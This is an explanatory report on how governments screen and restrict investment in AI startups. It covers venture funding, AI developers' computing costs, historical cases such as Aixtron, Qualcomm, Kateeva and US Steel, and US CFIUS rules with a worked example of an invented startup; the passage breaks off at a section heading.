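# Government limits on who may fund AI startups

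## How governments screen investment, and why AI startups need outside money

In investment screening, a government reviews an investment before or after it is made, and can approve it, attach conditions, block it or reverse it. In July 2026, for example, Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models and restricting who may fund domestic AI startups.

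Government screening of foreign investment predates the AI industry. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, count 37 countries that have adopted screening rules since 1995. In the United States, officials long concentrated on deals that would give a foreigner control of a company. But a startup typically sells partial stakes to a changing group of investors, so a government that wants a say over its funding has to decide which stakes matter. That depends on how the stakes are sold and what investors get with them.

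### How a startup raises money

A young company with little profit has trouble borrowing, so it sells new shares instead. Venture capital is money that investors give to such companies in exchange for shares, usually in successive rounds as the company grows. In each round, the company and the investors agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the whole company is worth before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is that amount plus the new money.

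In February 2026, for example, ChatGPT's developer OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). More investors joined before the round closed, bringing the total to $122 billion and the valuation to $852 billion, including the new money. The new investors together get about 14% of the company (122/852), assuming all the money arrives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) explains that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

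One investor, the lead, usually negotiates the price and terms, and others then join on much the same terms. The group that funds a round together is a syndicate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had more than 300 backers over its life, and Business Standard's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* traces who led its main rounds:

| When | Money raised | Valuation | Led by |
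|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million | $461 million | Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer |
| 2022 | $580 million | $3 billion | Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange |
| 2023 | $450 million | $4.5 billion | Spark Capital |
| Late 2023 | over $750 million | about $18 billion | Menlo Ventures |
| Early 2025 | $3.5 billion | over $60 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
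| Late 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq |
| Early 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer and others |

Wealthy individuals led the first two rounds in the table, but later rounds were too large for most individuals to fund. Venture firms took over in 2023, and by early 2026 one of the leads was GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by a state). Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also invested between 2023 and 2025.

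Venture firms mostly invest other people's money. A general partner manages the fund, picks the companies and deals with the founders. Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at Spark, pushed her firm to lead the 2023 round while rival firms were looking at OpenAI. The limited partners, often pension funds and university endowments, supply the cash and stay passive. They can be based far from the startups they fund. American limited partners, for example, have been major backers of venture funds that invest in China, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*. A government that reads a startup's list of shareholders therefore learns who manages the money but may learn little about who supplied it.

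### What an investor gets besides shares

A large early investor usually negotiates for more than a share of future profits, which gives governments more to worry about. These additional benefits need not be in proportion to the investor's stake.

The best known is a seat on the board of directors, the body that hires and fires the chief executive and approves big decisions. A director votes and sees the company's plans, budgets and problems. Some investors settle for an observer seat, which lets them attend board meetings and read the papers without voting. For a government worried about secrets, an observer can matter nearly as much as a director, because both hear the same discussions.

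Investors may also get technical information that the company doesn't publish, which in an AI company could include training methods, unreleased test results or the design of a coming model. They often have veto rights too, so the company needs their consent to sell itself, issue shares that rank ahead of theirs, or change its charter. An investor can use a veto to block a sale or a rescue, but not to force the company to act. Venture investors also give advice, help with hiring and introduce the company to customers, which is part of why founders choose one investor over another.

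The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to how much control it has over a company. When Anthropic prepared to list on the stock market in November 2026, it proposed a single special share that would give its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust would elect most of the board, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further in its first outside funding round. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* describes a limited partnership that gave no votes to investors other than a state-backed fund.

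It also doesn't fully show who knows what about a company, because an investor with no board seat can learn a fair amount as a supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also rent it computing power, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

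### Why AI developers need so much of it

Computing costs are why AI companies raise money on a scale that no startup did before them. Training a leading model means running huge numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months before the model earns anything. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent about $8.9 billion on computing. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.4 billion of that spending, and most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Today's models therefore bring in several times what the computing to serve customers costs, but much of the money goes into developing the next ones.

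Timing makes this worse because, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and can't pay if it orders too much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company has committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some of the contracts may require payment even if the machines sit idle.

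Anthropic's revenue could just about cover the first year of these commitments. In early 2026 GIC put that revenue at an annual pace of $14 billion; by the end of October the pace was $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The first year's $70.7 billion would take nearly nine-tenths of that, before salaries or any other costs. From then until the end of 2030 the commitments average roughly $117 billion a year, well above October's pace. To meet them, Anthropic will need either continued fast sales growth or more money from investors.

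OpenAI relies on investors more heavily than Anthropic does. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC. Anthropic's operating margin in the same quarter was about minus 3%. In February, OpenAI had told investors to expect a computing bill of around $600 billion. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion and projected a cash burn of $278 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

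Sums like these have raised AI companies' share of the world's venture funding from 7% in 2023 to 15% in 2024 and more than a quarter in 2025, according to Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026). They have also pushed developers towards investors who can write very large checks. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round. In November 2026 Anthropic became the first major developer of frontier models to sell shares to the public. That sale and a private one alongside it raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, some of which went to existing shareholders who sold shares. The private buyers, listed in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), were almost all chip companies and cloud providers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

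Even so, the supply of money has limits. In autumn 2026, OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after reassessing investor demand. A group from the United Arab Emirates joined the round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A company in that position will be affected if a government bars some of the willing investors.

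### The tools of screening

Governments have several ways to do that, and the main difference between them is how much of the deal survives.

Notification is the mildest form of screening. The investor or the company must tell the government about a deal, in some cases before it closes. The United Kingdom requires this in 17 sensitive sectors. Notification alone doesn't block any deals, but through it officials learn of deals they would otherwise hear about late or never.

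In a review, officials examine who is behind the investor, what the company makes, and what the investor would be able to see or decide. Many governments can also review a deal that nobody reported to them. Paine and colleagues point out that British officials can do so up to five years after completion. That is uncomfortably long for a startup, which by then will have spent the money and raised two or three more rounds.

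If a review finds a problem, officials may still allow the deal under a mitigation agreement, a set of conditions that the investor and the company accept. The agreement might keep the investor off the board, block its access to source code and customer data, or require a government-approved security officer. Conditions are easier to include while a contract is being drafted than to add afterward, and American officials now encourage investors to talk to them before filing, according to Meridian International Center's *How the United States Is Modernizing Investment Security for the AI Era* (2026), a summary of a briefing with the Treasury official in charge of investment security.

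A government can also prohibit investments, either by blocking a particular deal after reviewing it or by banning a whole category in advance. Under a category ban, investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is covered.

A forced sale or unwinding is the most drastic tool because it applies to deals that have already closed. The investor must sell or give back what it bought. This can be simple for a small block of shares, but for a whole company it may mean separating staff, code and customer accounts that the buyer has already begun to merge with its own. China forced an unwinding in 2026, when its state planning agency made the American company Meta reverse its $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus, as Quartz (2026) reported.

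Informal guidance, in which officials privately tell a company what to do without publishing a rule, doesn't fit anywhere on this scale. In April 2026, for example, news reports said Chinese regulators had told several technology companies to reject American money unless the government approved it. Such guidance can be as binding as a ban or little more than a hint, and outsiders usually can't tell which because they rely on leaks. A company that objects also has no written rule to challenge.

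### Which direction, and how big a stake

Governments can apply all of these tools to investment coming in or going out. Inbound screening covers foreign investment in domestic companies, and is what most countries mean by investment screening. Outbound screening limits what a country's own investors may fund abroad. US outbound rules, in force since January 2025, cover semiconductors, quantum technology and certain AI systems in China, Hong Kong and Macau. They require investors to report some deals and prohibit others. Both kinds of screening can apply to the same deal. For example, an American fund that wants shares in a Chinese AI startup may need to comply with US outbound rules and Chinese inbound rules.

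Older screening laws mostly covered investments that gave the investor control, meaning the power to decide important matters in a company. An investor can have control with less than half of the shares if the other owners are scattered or hold shares with less voting power. Newer laws also cover minority stakes. Germany lowered its threshold for high-tech companies to 20%. The United States instead based review on the investor's rights. Under the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018, a foreign stake that gives no control can still be reviewed if the investor gets a board seat, private technical information, or a part in substantive decisions about sensitive technology, infrastructure or data.

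A 20% ownership threshold is easy to apply, but it would miss an investor who holds 5% and sits on the board, which is a fairly ordinary arrangement in venture capital. A test based on the investor's rights would cover that case, but officials and lawyers would have to read the agreements behind each funding round.

### What governments say they want

The American law of 2018 was meant to stop technology transfer. Its supporters feared that Chinese investors would use stakes in American technology companies to acquire sensitive know-how and intellectual property.

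The same law also covers businesses that hold sensitive personal data on American citizens, because a foreign owner might gain access to that data.

Governments also want to prevent foreign influence on a company's direction. An investor with a vote on the board could press the company to drop a product, move its research or refuse a government customer.

Some governments want to keep promising companies at home. Chinese regulators have consulted AI and chip companies about restricting foreign acquisitions of domestic startups, according to a Financial Times report cited in Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. The sale of Manus had raised concern that other founders would take advanced technology offshore.

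Outbound rules, by contrast, aim to deny rivals money and expertise. The reasoning is that an American venture firm that backs a Chinese AI developer supplies cash along with the advice, contacts and reputation that help a young company grow.

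## Earlier cases in chips, displays, defence and steel

Cases from other industries are easier to judge than those in AI, because enough time has passed to see what became of the companies.

### Aixtron and Lattice

Aixtron, a German company, makes machines that deposit thin layers of atoms on semiconductor wafers. Customers use the machines to produce LEDs, lasers and solar cells. The technology also has uses in radar and satellite communications, and the American defence contractor Northrop Grumman was a customer, according to BloombergQuint's *Obama Impedes Chinese Takeover of Aixtron on Security Risk* (2016). In 2016 a Chinese investment fund, Fujian Grand Chip, offered €670 million for the company. The German government cleared the deal and then withdrew its clearance, according to Semiconductor Today (2016). In December President Barack Obama blocked the American part of the deal.

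Obama's 2016 order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of a Controlling Interest in Aixtron SE*, prohibited only the purchase of Aixtron's US business, because American law gave him no power over the sale of a German company as such. The ban covered a California subsidiary, its shares and the assets it used, including US patents. Fewer than a fifth of Aixtron's 713 employees worked in the United States. The buyer still dropped the whole takeover, according to IndustryWeek's *Chinese Firm Scraps Aixtron Deal after US Block*.

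The stated concern was Aixtron's know-how. A Treasury statement, quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *President Obama blocks proposed Chinese acquisition of controlling interest*, cited the military applications of the company's "overall technical body of knowledge and experience", which is much broader than any one product or patent. Officials also looked beyond the bidder's location to its backers. The bidder was German, its parent was in Luxembourg, and a Chinese partnership was behind both. A unit of a state-backed Chinese chip fund was to provide part of the money.

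Nine months later President Donald Trump blocked the $1.3 billion purchase of Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon chipmaker. The would-be buyer, Canyon Bridge, was a US-based private equity firm, but its money reportedly came from the Chinese government, according to Jalinous, Mildorf and Schomig (2017), in *CFIUS*. It was only the fourth deal a president had blocked under the CFIUS law. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision* cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the deal, the security of the chip supply and the US government's use of Lattice products.

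Lattice had tried to save the sale by promising to double its American workforce to 700 (Simpson Thacher, 2017). It had also negotiated with CFIUS over conditions, but the two sides couldn't agree on any, according to Lattice Semiconductor (2017).

An American address didn't help Canyon Bridge, because officials cared about who supplied the fund's money. A venture capital fund with a general partner in California and a foreign limited partner could face the same question. Trump later ordered another buyer, HieFo, to sell a chip business it had acquired from the American company EMCORE. HieFo is a Delaware corporation, but the US Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* describes it as a foreign person.

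Both blocked companies did well in the end. Aixtron at first warned of possible job cuts, and it sold its memory-chip equipment line to a South Korean firm with CFIUS approval, according to Compound Semiconductor's *CFIUS says yes to Aixtron*. Its annual revenue was around €200 million at the time of the Chinese bid. By 2025 it had reached €556.6 million, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Aixtron posts robust results in a tough market*. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was €183.6 million, helped by demand from AI data centres, according to Semiconductor Today's *Aixtron’s revenue grow 60% in Q3*.

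Lattice makes chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture, and AI servers use more and more of them. In November 2026 the company was worth roughly $13.5 billion, about ten times what Canyon Bridge had offered, according to International Business Times' *Lattice Semiconductor Stock Surges as AI Data Center Demand Drives Record Revenue*. The blocks kept both businesses out of Chinese ownership. It is hard to credit them with the growth, though, because much of it came years later from an AI boom that few investors had expected.

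### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

In 2018 the American government stopped a much larger chip deal for a different reason. Broadcom, then based in Singapore, wanted to buy Qualcomm, an American company that designs phone chips and owns many of the patents behind mobile networks. Qualcomm's board rejected the offer, which ended up at about $117 billion. Broadcom then asked Qualcomm's shareholders to elect Broadcom's candidates to the board.

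CFIUS made Qualcomm postpone its shareholder meeting before the vote could take place. In a letter of March 5, 2018, a Treasury official explained the decision, mentioning Broadcom's dealings with other foreign companies but focusing on research spending. Broadcom had a reputation for buying companies and cutting their long-term research to raise profits. The official argued that if it did that to Qualcomm, the United States would lose influence over the technical standards for 5G networks to the Chinese company Huawei.

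Broadcom promised to keep up the research and was already moving its legal home to the United States. A week after the letter, Trump prohibited the takeover anyway and barred all 15 of Broadcom's candidates from standing for Qualcomm's board. Broadcom withdrew its bid, and Qualcomm remained independent. Broadcom finished its move and later bought other American technology companies.

The letter's reasoning is awkward because an American buyer could have cut Qualcomm's research just as deeply without CFIUS having any say. The cuts were a matter for investment screening only because Broadcom was foreign, and it became an American company within weeks. By November 2026, Broadcom was listed among the companies buying Anthropic shares privately.

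The ground is also very broad. A government that accepts it can object to investors who would never pass on a secret, just because they might push a company towards quick profits. Many investors in AI developers will want quick profits at some point.

### Kateeva and the cost of having no other investor

The Chinese investment in Kateeva is a useful comparison because nobody blocked it. Three postdoctoral researchers founded the company in 2008 to commercialise federally funded work at MIT. It built large inkjet printers for making OLED displays, the thin, flexible kind found in phones and expensive televisions. *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the company's later history.

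Well-regarded American venture firms, including Spark Capital, funded Kateeva's first three rounds. By 2013 they were losing patience. Kateeva was taking longer and needing more money than they had expected, and venture capital was moving to software, where companies such as Uber and Pinterest had grown fast. Alain Harrus, who ran Kateeva from 2013 to 2020, later recalled that many investors found it "preposterous" for an independent American company to sell factory equipment to an industry whose factories were all in Asia.

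In 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million, mostly from Chinese investors. Two of the lead investors, BOE and TCL, made displays and were Kateeva's customers. The third, Redview Capital, was a private equity firm with links to the family of a former Chinese premier. All three got board seats, according to FinSMEs (2016). At the time CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreigner control, a gap that FIRRMA narrowed two years later.

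Kateeva then planned to list on the American stock market but withdrew in 2018, when conditions in the industry were poor. By late 2019 it was close to bankruptcy. With no alternatives left, it borrowed $15 million from a Chinese finance firm, about a sixth of the amount raised in its 2016 round, and the loan shifted control of the board to Chinese investors. Layoffs followed, and most of the original executives left.

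The trade press puts much of the blame for the American firm Kateeva's decline on a Korean customer, Samsung, rather than on Chinese money. Kateeva had doubled its staff because it expected a large order from Samsung. Display Daily reports that Samsung gave the order to its own subsidiary, SEMES, whose machine was worse but cost half as much. Samsung did so partly because it feared that Kateeva would sell the same technology to Chinese display makers. Mertens (2020), in *Kateeve announces massive layoffs*, reports 144 job losses and also attributes them to the lost order.

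Kateeva's later history is just as mixed. In 2022 a Korean partner lent it about $12 million on terms under which it could have lost its patents, according to OLED-Info's *Kateeva did not yet receive any QD-OLED inkjet printers orders from SDC*. OLED-Info's *Kateeva* (2023) reports that the company's newer printers failed Samsung's tests. By 2024 Kateeva still had its headquarters in California and designed its machines there, but it built machines in Shaoxing, China, for its Chinese customers. It had also just won an order from BOE. These 2024 details come from OLED-Info's *A Conversation with Kateeva CEO, Bin Liu* (2024), an interview that the company paid for.

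Manufacturing clearly moved, but the evidence that the core know-how went with it is thinner. Paine and colleagues say only that key intellectual property "appeared to shift" to China. They also describe the dilemma for officials. If CFIUS had been able to block the 2016 round and had done so, the technology might have stayed in America, or Kateeva might have failed three years earlier. Blocking a foreign investment does little good if no domestic investor wants to fund the company.

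### Foreign-owned defence contractors

The Pentagon allows foreign investment in companies that do classified work, but keeps the investors away from secrets. A company needs its own security clearance to do this work, and the US government checks whether it is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign party has the power, even if it never uses it, to direct the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. Such a company can't hold a clearance until it accepts protections, which get stricter as the foreign party's power grows.

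If a foreign shareholder has a small stake and no right to a board seat, the company's board only has to pass a resolution that shuts the shareholder out of classified matters. If the foreign party owns the whole company, the company usually needs a special security agreement. The parent can still put people on the board, but they must be outnumbered by independent directors, who are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the parent. A permanent committee of cleared directors oversees security, and the company has to control visits and electronic communication between its staff and the parent's.

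Under a stricter arrangement, called a proxy agreement, the owner gives its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances, who run the business without the owner's involvement. The owner still collects the profits but has a say in only a few decisions, such as selling the company, merging it or filing for bankruptcy.

Britain's BAE Systems owns all of its American arm, which is one of the Pentagon's larger suppliers. The American arm has operated for years under a special security agreement, and the parent's executives can't see much of what it does. Mitigation agreements for startups separate ownership from access in the same way.

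The defence version depends on conditions that startups usually lack. Classified information is marked, kept in approved rooms and computer systems, and shared only with people on a list. In a young AI company, an important training trick may be in a chat message or somebody's head. A company with twenty employees would also struggle to find and pay outside directors with security clearances. The arrangement better suits large suppliers, including AI developers that take on classified work and so fall directly under the FOCI rules.

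### The golden share in US Steel

In the steel case, the government took a permanent say in the company. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. President Joe Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025, saying that foreign ownership could endanger the domestic steel supply. Japan is a close American ally, and hardly anyone suggested that Nippon Steel wanted to obtain military secrets. Know-how was more likely to flow to US Steel, since Nippon Steel was the more advanced producer.

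Trump ordered a new review and let the purchase go ahead that June. In return, Nippon Steel signed a national security agreement, promised $11 billion of investment and no layoffs, and gave the government a "golden share", according to Mondaq. A golden share is a single share with special veto rights, which European governments used in the 1980s and 1990s to keep some control over companies they were privatising.

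The American one pays no dividend, and Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary shares. But US Steel needs the president's consent, or that of someone he names, before it can:

- cut the promised investment
- change its name, or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the country
- move production or jobs abroad
- close or idle certain American plants
- buy certain competing American businesses

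The government can also appoint one of the independent directors.

The share affected a business decision within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers there. The administration told the company that Trump would use his veto, and US Steel dropped the plan. Nobody had claimed that the plant's output was a security problem in any narrow sense. A government with a veto over ordinary business decisions can use it for political reasons, such as protecting jobs in a particular town.

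A similar share in an AI developer could let a state veto a sale, a move abroad or the closure of a laboratory, but it couldn't make the company do good research. It might also put off later investors, who would have to guess how a future president would use the veto. US Steel has a single owner that accepted the terms to get the deal approved, whereas a startup has to persuade new investors every year or two.

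### What China refused before 2021

China had turned away foreign buyers before its current security review rules took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, names two landmark cases, Coca-Cola's bid for the juice maker Huiyuan and the American private equity firm Carlyle's bid for the machinery maker Xugong. Zhou sees both as showing the same instinct to protect strategic businesses that officials later applied to AI, but neither bid was formally prohibited on security grounds.

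China's Ministry of Commerce rejected Coca-Cola's $2.4 billion offer for the juice maker Huiyuan in March 2009 under the Anti-Monopoly Law, then less than a year old. It found that Coca-Cola could use its strength in fizzy drinks to put pressure on smaller juice producers. Many foreign lawyers suspected that the real aim was to keep a famous Chinese brand in Chinese hands, but the published decision was based on competition. Huiyuan later ran into debt and left the Hong Kong stock exchange in 2021.

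In 2005 Carlyle agreed to buy 85% of Xugong's main machinery business for $375 million. An executive at a rival Chinese company attacked the sale online as a threat to the country's economic security, and the argument spread to the press and officials. Carlyle cut its proposed stake to 50% and then to 45%, but the Chinese government neither approved the deal nor formally refused it, and the agreement lapsed in 2008. Xugong, now better known as XCMG, grew into one of the world's largest makers of construction machinery without Carlyle's money.

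A government can thus stop an investment by not ruling on it, and as with informal guidance, the buyer has no decision to challenge. A three-year delay would have the same effect as a ban on a startup that needs cash within months.

### Where AI companies differ

These precedents fit AI companies only loosely, partly because AI companies have fewer assets that a government can easily control or monitor. Obama's order could cover Aixtron's California subsidiary and its US patents, and officials can see whether US Steel has closed a plant. Much of an AI startup's value lies in code, trained models and the people who know how to build the next model. According to Display Daily, Samsung worried that if it bought Kateeva, key employees would leave and rebuild the technology for Chinese customers. Kateeva's machines were the size of a room, whereas engineers who train AI models can start again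 wherever they can rent enough computing power.

The sums in AI are also much larger. Anthropic's round of May 2026 raised $65 billion, more than 700 times what Kateeva raised in 2016. Kateeva suffered because American investors preferred software, but those investors now want to fund AI companies, so an ordinary AI startup should find it easier to replace a foreign backer. That is less true of the largest developers, which have few possible backers, though a $15 million loan would be far too small to give a lender control of their boards.

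Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI. Aixtron's machines had both, but officials could name the military uses. A general-purpose AI model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in an enemy's, and its developer may not know in advance everything it can do.

This problem has come up before with software. Akcigit and colleagues cite an example from a 2022 Pentagon report. Skyline Software Systems, a Virginia company, makes programs that turn images of the earth into realistic 3D landscapes. Civilian customers use them to plan utility lines and mines, and armed forces use them to rehearse missions and operate drones. Skyline took funding from the US Army and, in 2013, from a Beijing company, which later displayed the technology on its website under the heading "military and national defense". It is hard to see what condition on that investment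 would have let the Beijing company share in the software's use for mining but not in its military uses.

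## The United States: review of foreign stakes in AI startups

In 2018 Congress gave officials power over deals like the one at Kateeva, partly because of a Pentagon study of Chinese money in venture capital.

### The study behind the 2018 law

*China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018) is a study from the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office set up to bring commercial technology into the armed forces. Brown and Singh counted 1,201 American funding rounds between January 2010 and October 2017 that had at least one investor from mainland China or Hong Kong. Those rounds raised about $31 billion, or 8% of all investment in early-stage American technology companies in the period. The share peaked at 16% in 2015 and then settled at around 10%. Chinese investors took part in 81 funding rounds for AI companies, which raised roughly $1.3 billion, nearly all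 of it from 2014 onwards.

These sums overstate Chinese investment because they include every investor's money. If a Chinese fund put $1 million into a $20 million round, the whole $20 million was counted. For 2015, Brown and Singh estimated that Chinese investors contributed $3 billion to $4 billion of the $11.5 billion total. If AI rounds had a similar mix of investors, Chinese investors put about $400 million into American AI startups in nearly eight years, less than Anthropic raised in 2022.

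The case for new powers rested more on the access investors gained than on how much they invested. A third of the Chinese deals were in seed rounds, usually the first outside money a company takes, and another quarter were in the round after that. Investors at that stage get an early look at unproven technology. Brown and Singh also worried about military and security uses. For example, image recognition built for online shopping could help track terrorists. Export controls were not designed for early-stage technology, and no part of the government monitored venture deals.

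The deal counts are good evidence that officials were not seeing a growing kind of investment. But they don't measure how much any investor learned, and Brown and Singh described investment as one of several routes to acquiring technology, along with espionage, hacking and academic exchange.

The study circulated inside the government from early 2017, about a year before it became public. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, cited it as an inspiration for the bill he introduced that year to widen the review of foreign investment, according to MacroPolo (2018). Congress passed an amended version, FIRRMA, in August 2018. The Treasury began testing parts of the law in a pilot programme that November, and the main regulations took effect on February 13, 2020.

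### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, is made up of nine federal departments and offices and chaired by the Treasury. Before FIRRMA, it could review only deals that gave a foreigner control. Control did not require a majority stake. A 30% shareholder who could veto the budget and the choice of chief executive could have control without ever using those vetoes. The Treasury kept the old definition of control, according to its *Pilot Program FAQs*, and extended review to some stakes that fall short of it.

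CFIUS can review a foreign stake that doesn't give control only if the company works with critical technologies, runs or supplies certain critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data on Americans. The investor must also get a board or observer seat, the right to nominate someone to one, access to private technical information, or a part in substantive decisions beyond voting its shares.

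The rules set no minimum stake. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out when they were new that even a stake of 1% or less could qualify. An investor can also own 15% of an AI startup and be outside the committee's jurisdiction if it has no control and none of those rights.

### When the parties have to file

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Companies file anyway because clearance gives them a "safe harbour". Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, neither it nor the president will reopen it, except in cases such as when the parties gave false information or broke a mitigation agreement.

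eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, the government's online text of the rule, lists the exceptions. Filing is compulsory when an investor backed by a foreign state acquires a "substantial interest" in one of the sensitive kinds of company. Under the regulations' definition, the investor must be taking at least 25% of the votes in the company, and a single foreign government must hold at least 49% of the investor.

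A company's technology can also make filing compulsory, even if no government is involved. The parties must file if exporting the company's critical technology to the investor would need a US licence and the investor is getting control or one of the rights listed above. The licence requirement depends on the investor's home country, so two foreign funds could buy identical stakes and only one would have to file.

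Whether the parties must file can also depend on who owns the investor. In one of the official examples, the buyer comes from a country to which the technology can be exported without a licence. But 25% of the buyer's voting shares belong to a national of another country, for which the exporter would need a licence, so the parties must file. The Treasury adopted this licence test in September 2020 to replace an earlier one based on industry codes, according to the Federal Register.

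The parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes. If they don't, they risk a fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

### From filing to decision

Parties can choose between a short form, called a declaration, and a full notice. A declaration is free, while a notice costs $7,500 for a deal worth between $5 million and $50 million and takes lawyers far more time.

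| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days |
| Review of a notice | 45 days |
| Investigation, if officials need longer | up to 45 more days |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days |
| President's decision, if CFIUS refers the case | 15 days |

After assessing a declaration, CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it can't reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. In the last case, the parties may close the deal, but without a safe harbour.

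The legal time limit for a review starts to run only when CFIUS accepts the filing, which in 2025 took about a week for a declaration. It also pauses when Congress fails to fund the government. Funding lapses in late 2025 and early 2026 paused it for active cases for more than 120 days in total, according to the 2025 annual report of CFIUS. A startup with four months of cash left could run out of money during pauses of that length.

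When officials find a risk, they usually try to negotiate a mitigation agreement. Measures in 2025 included approved security officers, limits on sharing technical information, separate computer networks, requirements to keep certain facilities and equipment in the United States, and restrictions on communication between the company and the investor.

If CFIUS finds no adequate conditions, it can refer the deal to the president, who may prohibit it or order the investor to sell, and must announce the decision publicly. Companies filed 2,263 notices from 2016 to 2025, and presidents issued only nine decisions. Investors who learn that CFIUS objects tend to withdraw before the president decides. In 2025 the parties to seven notices abandoned their deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they didn't want the ones it proposed.

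### One funding round with three foreign investors

Petrel, an invented startup, trains AI models to help engineers design advanced chips. Its software needs a licence for export to many countries, which makes it a critical technology. Petrel is selling 46% of its shares in a round that values the company at $100 million, including the new money.

A private fund from Singapore is paying $6 million for 6% of Petrel and wants to send an observer to board meetings. The observer seat is enough for CFIUS to review the stake. If Petrel would need a licence to export its software to Singapore, the parties also have to file. They would probably choose a declaration, which takes five or six weeks if all goes well. The fund could avoid the wait by giving up the observer seat and accepting ordinary financial reports instead.

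When filing is compulsory, a foreign investor can't pay for its shares now and delay the filing by taking its board seat after clearance. The Treasury ruled this out in guidance of May 2023, discussed on LexBlog. The parties must file at least 30 days before the first transfer of shares, even if the investor gets its special rights later.

An American-run venture fund is buying 10% of Petrel for $10 million, and one of its limited partners is a Chinese insurer. The insurer has a seat on the fund's advisory board, which only gives advice. It can't block investments or dismiss the general partner by itself, and it sees none of Petrel's technical information. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, its indirect stake is therefore outside CFIUS review, regardless of its nationality. If the general partner arranged for the insurer to receive Petrel's unpublished technical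 information, the insurer would need its own filing, but the American fund would not.

A fund wholly owned by a foreign government buys the remaining 30% for $30 million and gets a board seat. Its stake is above the 25% threshold, so the parties must file whether or not Petrel would need an export licence for that country. If the fund also gets vetoes over important decisions, it may have control. A deal that gives a foreign government control goes on to the investigation stage unless officials are already satisfied that it is harmless. The parties would do well to start with a full notice, allow at least three months and expect conditions, such as limits on what the fund's director may see.

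Petrel would probably take the American fund's money at once and let the others join as CFIUS clears them. It would have $10 million of the $46 million for the first month or so, then $16 million until CFIUS cleared the state-owned fund. If CFIUS objected to that fund, Petrel would have to raise the remaining $30 million elsewhere or scale back its plans.

### When an AI model counts as critical technology

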